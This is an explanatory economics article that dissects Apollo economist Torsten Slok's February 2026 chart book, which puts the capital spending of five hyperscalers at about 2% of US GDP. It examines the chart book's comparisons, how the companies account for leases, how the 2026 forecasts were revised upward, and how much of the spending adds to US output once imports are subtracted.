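# Torsten Slok's 2026 chart book on data-center spending as a share of US GDP

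## The chart book and the terms needed to read it

In February 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a set of charts on how much five large American technology companies were likely to spend that year on buildings, computer chips and other long-lived assets. The companies are Amazon, Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their expected spending came to about $646 billion, or roughly 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Much of the money goes into data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which the companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

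*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the same five companies' spending at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. It estimates that a single AI campus drawing 200 megawatts costs roughly $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for real estate and power supply. Such rapid growth raises the worry that if AI earns less than the companies hope, they may cut spending sharply, which would hurt their suppliers and lenders and possibly the wider economy. Articles and blog posts about the boom and its risks have since cited Slok's 2% figure, usually in a single sentence. To judge the figure, readers need to know what spending Slok counted and what he divided it by.

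### The document and its authors

Slok joined Apollo in August 2020 after fifteen years at Deutsche Bank, and before that worked at the International Monetary Fund and the OECD. Apollo invests other people's money and makes large loans to companies. Apollo (2026) describes itself as "a key financing partner for some of the most innovative sectors", and AI is one of them. According to a press release quoted in *Blackstone and Apollo Throw Billions at AI Chips* (2026), Apollo led a first tranche of $35 billion in June 2026 to pay for computing capacity for the AI developer Anthropic. Slok therefore works for a firm that has invested its own and its clients' money in the AI boom. This matters less here than it might, because his numbers come mostly from official statistics and commercial data services, and other people can check them.

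In finance, a chart book is a slide deck of graphs with very little text. This one, *Putting the total amount of hyperscaler capex into perspective* (2026), by Slok, Shah and Galwankar, has fourteen slides: a title, a legal disclaimer, a one-page overview with seven numbered points, ten charts and a biography of Slok. Apollo presented it on its website in a short post, *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, which repeats the seven points almost word for word. The format is routine, and the same three authors had made another chart book the month before about the stock market, *The extreme weight of AI in the S&P 500* (2026). Two of the ten February charts also appear in Apollo's *Extreme Concentration in the S&P 500*.

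The chart book measures the size of the spending and does not judge whether it is wise. Slok and colleagues call the sum "enormous" and offer to put it into perspective, but they do not claim that the companies are spending too much or forecast a bust. Slok's opinions on such matters are in other notes from the same month. In Apollo's *Fed Pricing Reveals Market Expectations About the AI Adoption Pace* (2026), Slok argued that businesses would take much longer to adopt AI than the 12 to 18 months enthusiasts were predicting, and that the effect on productivity would be more muted. Another February note from Apollo raised Slok's estimate of "tail risks" to the US economy, meaning unlikely but severe outcomes, from 10% to 30%. One reason was that growth had come to depend on AI spending, so a disappointment in AI would make a recession more likely.

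### Capex, hyperscalers and GDP

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. It excludes wages and electricity bills. If a company buys a server for $300,000, the full price counts as capex in the year of purchase, even though the machine may run for five years and the company deducts the cost from its profits gradually. Some companies include finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) in the capex they announce to investors, and others leave them out, so the research group Epoch AI went back to the companies' financial filings for *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*.

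The hyperscalers are the largest operators of data centers. GlobeSt (2026), a news site for the property industry, describes the five in Slok's figures as the companies that dominate AI computing and the cloud, meaning computing power that customers rent over the internet. The term "hyperscaler" is loose, since Meta runs its data centers mainly for its own services but still counts as one. Slok's figures cover only these five companies, so the $646 billion excludes data centers that any other company builds and owns.

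GDP is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a year. "Final" keeps things from counting twice, so that the flour in a loaf of bread enters only through the price of the loaf. A share of GDP is then a plain division:

share of GDP = spending in a year ÷ GDP in that year

The chart book's figures imply a US GDP of about $32 trillion, since $646 billion in data-center spending is 2% of that amount.

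The phrase "share of GDP" can mislead, because the spending need not all be part of GDP. The five companies buy equipment made abroad, and they also build abroad. In a separate estimate of data-center spending within the United States, Epoch AI assumes that the American portion is about 70% for some kinds of equipment, in line with where the hyperscalers spend their capex. Slok's ratio includes the whole $646 billion. Spending can reasonably be compared with GDP without being part of it, but the 2% measures only the relative size of the spending, not how much of it adds to what the United States produces.

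Capex can be a high share of GDP without growing fast. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, published in August, Slok (2026) put hyperscaler capex at 1.4% of GDP in 2025. Changes in a share are measured in percentage points, so a move from there to 2% is a rise of 0.6 percentage points, not 0.6%. The share itself would have grown by more than 40%. Slok argued that the change in the share, not its level, adds to GDP or subtracts from it. If capex stayed at 2% of GDP for ten years, it would grow no faster than the economy, while a sudden fall from 2% to 1% would subtract from GDP. The February chart book gives a level for 2026 and a chart of earlier years from which a reader can work out the change.

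The last distinction is between a flow and a stock. A flow is an amount per period, such as a yearly salary. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the balance in a savings account. Capex and GDP are both flows, so it makes sense to divide one by the other, and the result hardly depends on the period chosen. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, added up the spending the five companies reported for the first three months of 2026 and got about $150 billion. That is about 2% of US GDP for the same quarter, which is close to Slok's figure for the year. The result of dividing a flow by a stock does depend on the period, and one of the comparisons in the chart book goes wrong for this reason.

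### The comparisons

Most of the ten charts compare $646 billion with another large sum. The table lists the main figures, and its right-hand column gives $646 billion as a percentage of each.

| What Slok and colleagues compare with capex | $ billion | $646 billion as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| US non-residential investment | 4,293 | 15% |
| US residential investment | 1,185 | 55% |
| US non-residential structures | 887 | 73% |
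| US manufacturing investment | 218 | 296% |
| Growth in US consumer spending, 2025 | 1,078 | 60% |
| Growth in US bank loans, 2025 | 711 | 91% |
| US federal interest payments | 970 | 67% |
| US defense spending | 917 | 70% |
| US corporate income tax receipts | 486 | 133% |
| GDP of Argentina | 683 | 95% |
| GDP of Sweden | 662 | 98% |
| GDP of Singapore | 574 | 113% |

The first row is the most useful, but it is absent from the overview's seven points, which may be why hardly anyone repeats it. Non-residential investment is what businesses in the United States spend on things such as buildings, equipment and software. It covers the same kind of spending as capex, in the same country and over the same length of time. Five companies' capex comes to about 15% of it. Some of their spending happens abroad, so 15% overstates their share of the domestic total, but the order of magnitude is still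 striking. When a few firms account for about a seventh of a country's business investment, changes in their spending plans can move the national figure. This is directly relevant to the fear of a bust, and the "2% of GDP" figure doesn't show it.

The other investment rows overlap, since structures are one part of non-residential investment, so adding the bars together would count structures twice. The comparison with structures is also lopsided, because Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which belongs under a different heading. Another chart shows the five companies' capex as a share of gross private domestic investment, which also includes housing and changes in inventories. That share doubled after 2023, and the chart's scale stops at 7%. This is consistent with the 15% figure, because the 7% chart ends in September 2025 and divides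 by the larger total, while the 15% is a forecast for 2026 as a share of business investment alone.

Bank lending is also a fair comparison if we use the yearly growth in US banks' outstanding loans, which is a flow like capex, rather than the total, which is a stock. That growth was $711 billion in 2025. If the hyperscalers borrowed their whole capex budget from US banks, they would take up about nine-tenths of a year's growth in lending. They pay for most of it out of their own cash, and much of what they borrow comes from elsewhere, but the figure gives some idea of what would happen to credit markets if they relied mainly on borrowing.

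The consumer spending figure is easy to misread on a quick look. The $1,078 billion is the amount by which Americans' spending rose in 2025, and total consumer spending is many times larger. Slok and colleagues therefore compare a full year of capex with the yearly change in consumer spending. The like-for-like comparison is with the change in capex. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts 2025 capex at $416 billion. On the chart book's forecast, capex would then rise by about $230 billion in 2026, roughly a fifth of the rise in consumer spending the year before. Vanguard's own 2026 figure is $777 billion, an increase of $361 billion, or about a third of that rise. Either proportion is remarkable for five companies, though both are below the 60% that the chart suggests at first sight.

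The comparisons with the federal budget convey little beyond size. The five companies' capex is a third larger than federal corporate income tax revenue and about 70% of defense spending, which most people know is high. No economic mechanism connects any of the budget figures to data centers, and the interest bill is a payment to lenders that buys nothing new. The comparisons also go out of date. Slok (2026), in *The Daily Spark*, a daily note to investors, put the federal interest bill at about $1.25 trillion in November 2026, well above the $970 billion in the chart book, though the two may not be the same measure.

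The chart book and Apollo's web post give different years for the $917 billion defense figure. The chart book's overview slide lists it as what defense spending "is expected" to be in 2026, while the web post lists it as the 2025 amount. The chart itself puts no year on the bar. At most one of the two labels can be right, unless the budget was the same in both years to the nearest billion. The discrepancy doesn't affect anything important, but anyone who quotes the figure with a year has to choose between the two.

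According to the overview, hyperscaler capex is "roughly equivalent to the size of GDP for Singapore, Sweden and Argentina". The comparison is with each country separately, since their combined GDP is $1,919 billion, about three times the capex. The chart gives each country its own bar. Argentina and Sweden are a little above the capex figure of $646 billion and Singapore is some way below it, followed by the United Arab Emirates, Austria, Thailand and Norway. The overview's wording is partly responsible for any confusion, because three lines later it says that capex exceeds the "combined" military spending of Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Japan, Italy and Canada, and there the reader is meant to add the figures together.

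Even on the correct reading, Sweden's GDP is a poor yardstick. The annual output of a country of some ten million people has no bearing on whether the United States, with an economy almost fifty times as large, can afford to spend that much on data centers, has the electricians and power plants to do it, or will earn the money back. The comparison shows only that $646 billion is a lot of money. Angelo (2026) had made the same comparison more than two weeks earlier, in *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors*.

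The comparison with stock markets is the weakest. Slok and colleagues write that hyperscaler capex is about the same size as the market capitalization of the stock markets of Belgium, Denmark and Indonesia, again taken one at a time. Market capitalization is the price of all the shares at a given moment, so it is a stock, while capex is a flow. The result therefore depends on the period chosen. A year of capex matches the Belgian stock market, a quarter's capex (about $160 billion) matches a quarter of it, and five years' capex would match it several times over, with the market's value the same in each case. The only reason to use a year is that companies report annually.

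The Council on Competitiveness, an American business group, got this point wrong in *Hyperscalers* (2026), a summary it published within days of the chart book. It wrote that the companies' own stock-market values, which run to trillions of dollars, "rival the size of entire stock markets" in Belgium, Denmark and Indonesia. The comparison is between market values, but on Slok's chart those three markets are each worth about $646 billion, so a company worth several trillion dollars is several times the size of any of them.

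In the remaining chart, Slok and colleagues compare the 2% with the capex of telecom companies during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. This is the book's only comparison with an earlier boom that ended badly, and making it properly requires more history than a bar chart can show.

### A February figure with a May date

Slok's chart book dates from February 2026, although some accounts place his figure in May. The title slide gives the month, the PDF is dated 22 February, and Apollo's web archive lists the accompanying post under February. Edwards (2026) quoted the line about $646 billion and 2% of GDP in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, published in the magazine Fortune on 23 February. Fortune published Lichtenberg's (2026) *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center build-out* on 25 February. It presented the line alongside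 a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's on data-center leases that the same five companies had signed but that had not yet begun. The Council on Competitiveness cited the chart book by title, authors and month on 28 February.

The May date seems to come from a second round of attention. Late that month the financial blog ZeroHedge ran ZeroHedge's *662 Billion Reasons To Worry*, which took up the Moody's report again because Apollo was then selling a very large debt deal for Anthropic to investors. A blogger's digest of 30 May, also called *662 Billion Reasons To Worry* (2026), has the $646 billion and the 2% in its first bullet point, with no indication that they were three months old. Someone who met the number there would naturally take it for a new one. (The 662 of the headline is the lease commitments, in billions of dollars, payable over many years. By coincidence it is also the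 GDP of Sweden in Slok's chart, and the two have nothing to do with each other.)

No separate May edition of the chart book has turned up, though Slok published other material that month. His slides for an appearance on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, *The impact of AI on the economy and financial markets* (2026), give the number of data centers, list AI spending among three "engines of growth" and show how much AI-related companies have been borrowing. They contain neither the $646 billion nor any figure for capex as a share of GDP. Apollo's note of 22 May, *IT Capex Now Accounts for More Than a Third*, measures the technology sector's share of all capex by the large companies in the S&P 500 stock index, not capex as a share of GDP.

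Three months matter more for this figure than for most economic statistics because it is a forecast, and the forecast was rising. Slok and colleagues cite FactSet, a firm that collects financial analysts' predictions, so $646 billion is roughly what analysts expected in February. By September Van Nieuwerburgh was writing of more than $800 billion for the same companies and the same year, and a later Apollo note, *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, puts the 2026 figure at about $1 trillion. The chart book still shows the old number, and the disclaimer on its second slide says Apollo has no duty to update it. Dating that number to May makes it look as though analysts had not raised their forecasts during the spring.

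The wording also changed as the $646 billion figure was repeated. Edwards kept Slok's phrase, "hyperscaler capex". Two days later Lichtenberg wrote of "total capital expenditure on data centers", and by the end of May the blogger's digest had shortened this to "data center spending". The five companies' capex includes things that are not data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery equipment, which makes the figure too high for its new label. It also omits every data center that another company builds, which makes the figure too low. The chart book does not show which error is larger.

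## Company accounts and forecasts: what the $646 billion counts

Slok and colleagues based the $646 billion figure for 2026 on FactSet's consensus forecast, which averages analysts' spending forecasts for each company. The analysts, who work at banks and research firms, usually start from a company's guidance, which is what its executives tell investors they expect to spend in the coming year, and adjust it up or down.

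### Guidance and consensus in February 2026

Most of the total comes from three announcements in late January and early February. Amazon said it would spend about $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. Chalfin and Pugh (2026) wrote in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* that all three were far above what analysts had expected.

Calendar-year figures for the other two companies, Microsoft and Oracle, are harder to establish. On its January call with investors, Microsoft reported spending $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025 and expected to spend somewhat less the following quarter, but it gave no dollar figure for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the big technology companies' spending, uses an estimate of $140 billion or more for Microsoft. Oracle's financial year ends in May,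 so its yearly guidance doesn't match a calendar year.

The $646 billion total appears to have been low even in February. Amazon's figure and the midpoints of the Alphabet and Meta ranges come to $505 billion, which leaves $141 billion for Microsoft and Oracle. Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft alone is nearly that much. Angelo had already counted more than $630 billion without Oracle. Also in February, *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) put the same five companies at $660 billion to $690 billion, and Chalfin and Pugh put the top five hyperscalers at about $750 billion.

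Slok and colleagues do not discuss the gap, but it has likely causes. Analysts update their forecasts on different dates, so the average still contains outdated forecasts for a few weeks after a surprise. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so a total based on financial years would include several months of 2025, when spending was lower. The forecasts may also differ in whether they include leases.

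Analysts' forecasts were still too low in the spring. In late April, Microsoft told investors that it would invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026, while analysts had expected $154.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A cruder method came closer for the five companies combined. Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to their filings from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 and found that spending grew 72% a year. It calculated that they would spend $770 billion in 2026 if that growth continued, and noted that analysts expected slower growth. By the autumn, the companies' own guidance exceeded Epoch AI's projection.

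### How leases change the count

Every quarter, each of the five companies reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, how much it paid for property and equipment. These filings are firmer evidence of spending than an announcement of a new data center or a forecast of demand, because they record money the company has already paid.

Companies differ in how they count rented buildings and equipment. Some leases are finance leases, which resemble purchases, and others are operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. Epoch AI found that Microsoft's announced capex includes the full value of new finance leases, plus equipment that has arrived but that Microsoft hasn't yet paid for. For leases, Meta includes only the debt it repays in the period. Alphabet and Oracle include only cash purchases.

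Suppose Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle each sign a $1 billion finance lease for identical new data centers and repay it evenly over 20 years. Microsoft would report $1 billion of capex in the quarter when the lease begins. Meta would report $50 million a year for 20 years, and Alphabet and Oracle would report none of the lease as capex.

Microsoft reported $37.5 billion of capex in a quarter when it paid $29.9 billion in cash, so its figure would have been a fifth lower if it had counted only cash, as Alphabet does. Adding up the five companies' announced figures therefore mixes different measures. Epoch AI avoids this by counting cash purchases plus new finance leases, but it has to estimate the leases for Meta and Oracle, which do not report them under the standard label, and it leaves out operating leases.

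In July an accounting change at Microsoft lowered the national total by about $15 billion. The company decided to treat its data centers and offices as lasting 25 years instead of 15. Under US accounting rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which it leaves out of capex. Because of this change, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex guidance from about $190 billion to about $175 billion. It told investors that its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

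### Where the money goes and what it buys

Company accounts are a poor guide to how much of this worldwide spending takes place in the United States. The trade news site CIO Dive reported a Synergy Research Group estimate that the United States has 55% of the world's hyperscale data-center capacity. That estimate includes operators besides Slok's five and covers existing data centers, not those under construction. As the previous section noted, Epoch AI assumes a US share of about 70% for some kinds of equipment. Applied to $646 billion, these percentages give $355 billion and $452 billion, or 1.1% and 1.4% of GDP. Some of that domestic spending pays for imported equipment.

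Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* describes the capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as overwhelmingly data-center infrastructure, with Amazon's retail business as the one exception. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon's capex, including finance leases, was $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of that, or 65%. (Fitzgerald gives the share as 73%, which does not match the dollar figures.) If the split were the same all year, about $77 billion of the $220 billion that Amazon now expects to spend in 2026 would go to warehouses, delivery and other spending outside AWS.

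AI spending is even harder to separate from spending on ordinary cloud computing, such as hosting websites or storing a firm's records. The companies say AI is driving the growth, but Epoch AI points out that they do not publish its exact share. In July Microsoft told investors that roughly two-thirds of its capex that quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and that customers were increasingly building products that use both AI and non-AI infrastructure. Some of the money only replaces old servers and networking equipment.

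The companies may not know the split when they buy the equipment. In January, Microsoft called its servers a "fungible fleet", meaning that it can move computing capacity between uses, and said it had shifted some to Azure, its cloud service, during the quarter. A chip bought for research can later be used to serve customers. Any figure for "AI capex" at these companies therefore depends on a judgment about what to call AI. Slok's term, hyperscaler capex, is the safest label for the $646 billion.

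### What other companies build

The total even leaves out some data centers that the hyperscalers themselves use. If a hyperscaler rents a data center on an operating lease, the developer pays for the building and the hyperscaler's rent is an ordinary running cost. Van Nieuwerburgh says the companies are shifting toward leases and joint ventures as their spending outgrows the cash they generate.

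Meta, for example, has a 20% share in data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start renting the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029, according to Fitzgerald. Others are paying the remaining 80%, about $33 billion, which will not appear in Meta's capex during construction. Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's own 20% would appear there.

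Smaller cloud firms and AI developers also build their own data centers, and Slok's total leaves out that spending. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This suggests that the omitted spending is substantial and that, by this measure, its share was shrinking. The estimate is worldwide and measures computing power instead of dollars, so the other 29% can't be read as the share of American spending that Slok's total misses.

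The five-company total also leaves out any chips that a customer outside the five buys and installs in an Oracle building. According to *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report by 龙 on Oracle's call with analysts, the company said in September that it had signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts that would need no extra money from Oracle, because customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware.

Power supply is a smaller omission, at least per campus. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that additional power infrastructure makes up $0.4 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus, or about 5%. When an electricity company pays for a new plant or transmission line, the cost goes into that company's accounts.

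Counting data centers instead of companies avoids most of these problems. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of the American AI data centers that are planned or under construction, whoever owns them, and gets an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. This measures American AI data centers directly, but it depends on projects that may be late or may never open, whereas most of the capex in a company's filings is money already spent.

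### How the 2026 total rose

Fitzgerald's tally shows how guidance for calendar 2026 changed over the year. The table excludes Oracle and gives all amounts in billions of dollars.

| Company | Early 2026 | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
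| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Klein's total for the five companies in the first quarter was roughly $150 billion, which amounts to $600 billion a year, less than Slok's figure. Forecasts then rose, partly because of inflation. About $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft announced in April came from higher component prices, which raise capex without adding servers. In a note of 28 July, Apollo (2026) reported that analysts had sharply raised their capex forecasts for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft within a month. In September, Van Nieuwerburgh gave a figure of more than $800 billion for all five companies.

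Oracle's plans help explain the higher total. The company expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027, according to *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026). But the definition matters here too, because Oracle expects its net cash capex to be no more than $70 billion, as 龙 reports.

Third-quarter spending, reported at the end of October, was the highest yet. Fitzgerald counts just over $210 billion for the four companies in the table, 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Oracle spent another $28.5 billion between June and August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). The total is about $239 billion, nearly 60% above Klein's first-quarter total, although the two sums may treat leases differently.

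Full-year guidance still slipped slightly. Microsoft reduced its figure to about $170 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes a report that links the quarter's lower-than-expected spending to other companies delivering capacity late, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. The reduction therefore isn't much evidence of a retreat from AI, but it shows that spending can fall short of a forecast because builders and suppliers are late. Alphabet faces the same kind of risk, since it would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its forecast range, after spending $51.4 billion in the third.

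The companies have so far indicated the direction of their 2027 spending but have not given totals. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, even though both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. The consensus that Slok reported in August was similar, at roughly 3% of GDP a year for the hyperscalers from 2027 to 2029. Apollo's later figure of about $1 trillion for 2026, mentioned in the previous section, is higher than the total of the five companies' own plans, so it may cover more companies or more kinds of lease.

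### Working out the share of GDP

Capex is in current dollars, so the right thing to divide it by is nominal GDP, which is GDP at current prices, without an adjustment for inflation. The value that the chart book implies, $32.3 trillion, is approximate, because "about 2%" is a rounded figure. For the latest capex total, the October guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion plus Oracle's $90 billion to $95 billion gives $810 billion to $835 billion. A figure of $820 billion is reasonable, though perhaps a little high, because Oracle's range runs to May 2027 and its spending has been growing. The same GDP then gives:

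$820 billion ÷ $32.3 trillion = 2.5%

The two shares do not depend much on the exact GDP figure. They would be 2.1% and 2.6% with a GDP of $31 trillion, and 2.0% and 2.5% with $33 trillion. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, or about 1.5% over the three months, while the four companies' capex grew by 22%. The agency first estimated the annual rate at 5.6%, and a revision of that size changes the level of GDP by less than 0.2%. Almost all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from capex.

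The share is higher for the third quarter alone. Spending of $239 billion is close to 3% of quarterly GDP, which is about $8.1 trillion (a quarter of $32.3 trillion). By late 2026 the five companies were already spending at about the rate that analysts had forecast for 2027. The companies' spending figures are worldwide totals, so they overstate spending in the United States. If 55% to 70% of the $820 billion stays in the country, the domestic share for all of 2026 is between 1.4% and 1.8% of GDP.

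The revision affects the change in the share more than its level. With $820 billion, the share rises about 1.1 percentage points from 2025, nearly twice the 0.6 points that the February forecast implied.

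## National accounts: how much of the spending adds to US output

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, adds up spending on final goods and services and then corrects for foreign trade:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption is what households buy. Investment covers buildings, equipment, software, research and housing, plus changes in firms' inventories, so capex on American data centers counts as investment. Imports are subtracted because the first three terms include goods and services made abroad, while GDP should include only what the country produces.

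Suppose a cloud company pays $50,000 for a server built abroad. Investment and imports each rise by $50,000, so GDP does not change. If the server first sits in a warehouse for three months, it counts as inventory investment during that time, and the net effect on GDP is still zero. The American electricians who connect it do add to GDP, because their work is domestic.

GDP subtracts imports only to cancel spending that the investment figure already includes. If companies had not bought the foreign chips, investment would have been lower by the same amount. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that net exports "weighed on growth" as chip imports surged. This is standard language in reports on GDP, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the economy would have grown faster if companies had bought fewer foreign chips.

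Most data-center projects combine foreign equipment with domestic labor and materials. If a company invests $100 and $75 of it goes on imports, then:

addition to US output = $100 − $75 = $25

The $100 is the gross contribution and the $25 is the net contribution.

Data-center spending equal to 2% of GDP, Slok's figure, directly adds perhaps a tenth of that to a year's growth. Only the rise in capex adds to growth, and the February forecast implied a rise of about $230 billion, or 0.75% of the previous year's GDP (about $30.5 trillion). If 55% to 70% of that rise is spent in the United States, the range from the previous section, the gross contribution is 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. If three-quarters of that then goes to imports, a little over 0.1 points remain. The higher capex total of $820 billion gives about 0.2 points. These estimates are rough and in current dollars, and they probably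 understate the domestic part slightly, because Amazon's warehouses need fewer imports than servers do.

### Furman's measurement

The 75% comes from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), who used official statistics instead of company accounts. In November Furman put spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. This matches the five companies' 2.5% only by coincidence, because Furman includes every owner but counts only spending in the United States.

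Much of the $840 billion would have happened without AI, since offices and telephone networks have always needed equipment. Furman therefore projects the trend of 2015 to 2022 forward and counts only the spending above it. This excess appeared in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. About 1 percentage point of it was imported equipment, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP, or something like $110 billion a year, as US output. Because the excess built up over a little more than two years, it directly added less than 0.2 points to growth in an average year. (Furman also ran the increase through a model of the whole economy, which the section on economic models covers.)

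Furman uses import shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction. The average is near the top of that range because the equipment costs far more than the building.

The average is also the least certain number in the calculation. Federal Reserve economists Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff say in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026) that about 90% of high-technology equipment comes from abroad. That is a gross share, or imports divided by investment. They also calculate a net share, which subtracts exports from imports first. By 2025 the gross share was almost 100% and the net share about 60%, according to the Federal Reserve's text descriptions of their charts (*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data*, 2026).

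The gap is so wide partly because the same chip can cross the border more than once. According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), many processors and components enter the United States from Asia, go to Mexico for assembly into servers, and return at a much higher price. Each arrival counts as an import, so the gross share overstates how much of the final investment is foreign.

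If imports make up 60% of investment, $100 of spending adds $40 to US output; if they make up 90%, it adds $10. At those shares, Furman's 1.3% of GDP shrinks to between 0.5% and 0.13%. Furman thinks the import share may be above 75%. CCIA, a technology industry group, cites a World Trade Organization estimate of 70% to 90% for computing equipment, but it is arguing against chip tariffs and has reason to stress how much the industry imports. Net imports seem to be an even larger share of investment in computers alone. Epoch AI finds that US investment in computers and net computer imports have both reached about $400 billion a year.

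### The fall in other investment

Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, according to Furman. But private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. That 0.7-percentage-point drop is more than twice the 0.3% of GDP that the data-center boom added directly, after subtracting imports. Because the drop is relative to GDP, this other investment may still have risen in dollars.

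Construction shows the same split. Over the past year, adjusted for building costs, spending on non-residential construction other than data centers and power fell 13%. Spending on factories fell 22%, and spending on offices and warehouses fell 13% each. Power construction, which in Furman's figures includes oil and gas, rose 6%, and some of that probably serves data centers.

AI does not explain the whole decline. Data centers compete with other projects for electricians, electricity and credit, and Rainey says they squeezed out home building in the third quarter, when housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%. But in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley attributes the weakness in housing to high mortgage rates and the jump in prices after the pandemic. Knightley also says that technology-industry construction other than data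 centers fell as the 2022 CHIPS Act's subsidies for American chip factories ran out. Both declines would have happened without a data-center boom, although the boom may have kept interest rates higher. National accounts show that one kind of investment rose while another fell, but they don't show how much of the fall the rise caused.

### Why estimates of AI's share of growth disagree

In May, Klein counted about $150 billion of first-quarter capex by the five companies, almost double their spending a year earlier. Taken at face value, that increase accounted for about 1 percentage point of the 6% growth in GDP in current dollars. But Klein found "much less than meets the eye" in the effect on growth, and added that the official numbers might be undercounting some of the activity. Klein also warned that the companies' numbers are hard to match to the BEA's.

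Slok's own estimate looks far larger. In a note of 19 November, he credited AI investment with roughly 1.3 percentage points of real (inflation-adjusted) GDP growth over the previous three quarters, or about 65% of the total. This is a different measure from Furman's 1.3% of GDP, because Slok measures a contribution to growth and includes software, whereas Furman measures the level of spending above its old trend and excludes software.

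Slok writes that the figures are gross and that the net boost is "likely somewhat smaller". That caveat is fair, but how much smaller depends on what makes up the 1.3 points. If it were all servers, subtracting imports would remove most of it. But Slok lists software first among the sources of the growth, and software is largely domestic, so subtracting imports would hardly reduce its contribution.

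Knightley's calculations separate the two choices, because all of them use the same official data. They give technology investment's share of GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026:

| What counts as technology investment | Share of growth, Q2 2026 | Average of four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data-center construction, gross | 50% | 47% |
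| Computers, related equipment and software, gross | 44% | 43% |
| The narrower group after subtracting net imports of computers and chips | 36% | 37% |

Changing the definition changes the estimate by about 6 points, and correcting for imports changes it by another 8. Knightley prefers the figure in the last row and rounds it to a third, but concedes that it probably includes some investment unrelated to AI. The gap between this estimate and Furman's smaller one comes mainly from software. Knightley assumes that AI accounts for most of the recent growth in software spending, which is much less certain than AI's role in server purchases.

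The import correction also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen added up contributions from software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusted for trade in computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the results. In the last quarter of 2025, the gross contribution was about 0.75 percentage points, and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, net imports subtracted 0.45 points, leaving a net contribution of 0.73.

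The fivefold increase in AI investment's estimated contribution to the economy over the winter probably overstates the real change, and part of it may be due to timing. A server that arrives in December and goes into a data center in February counts as an import in one quarter and equipment investment in the next. GDP accounts for this delay through inventories, but the Fed calculation leaves inventories out. Averaging the two quarters gives about 0.4 points, which is likely a better guide than either quarter alone.

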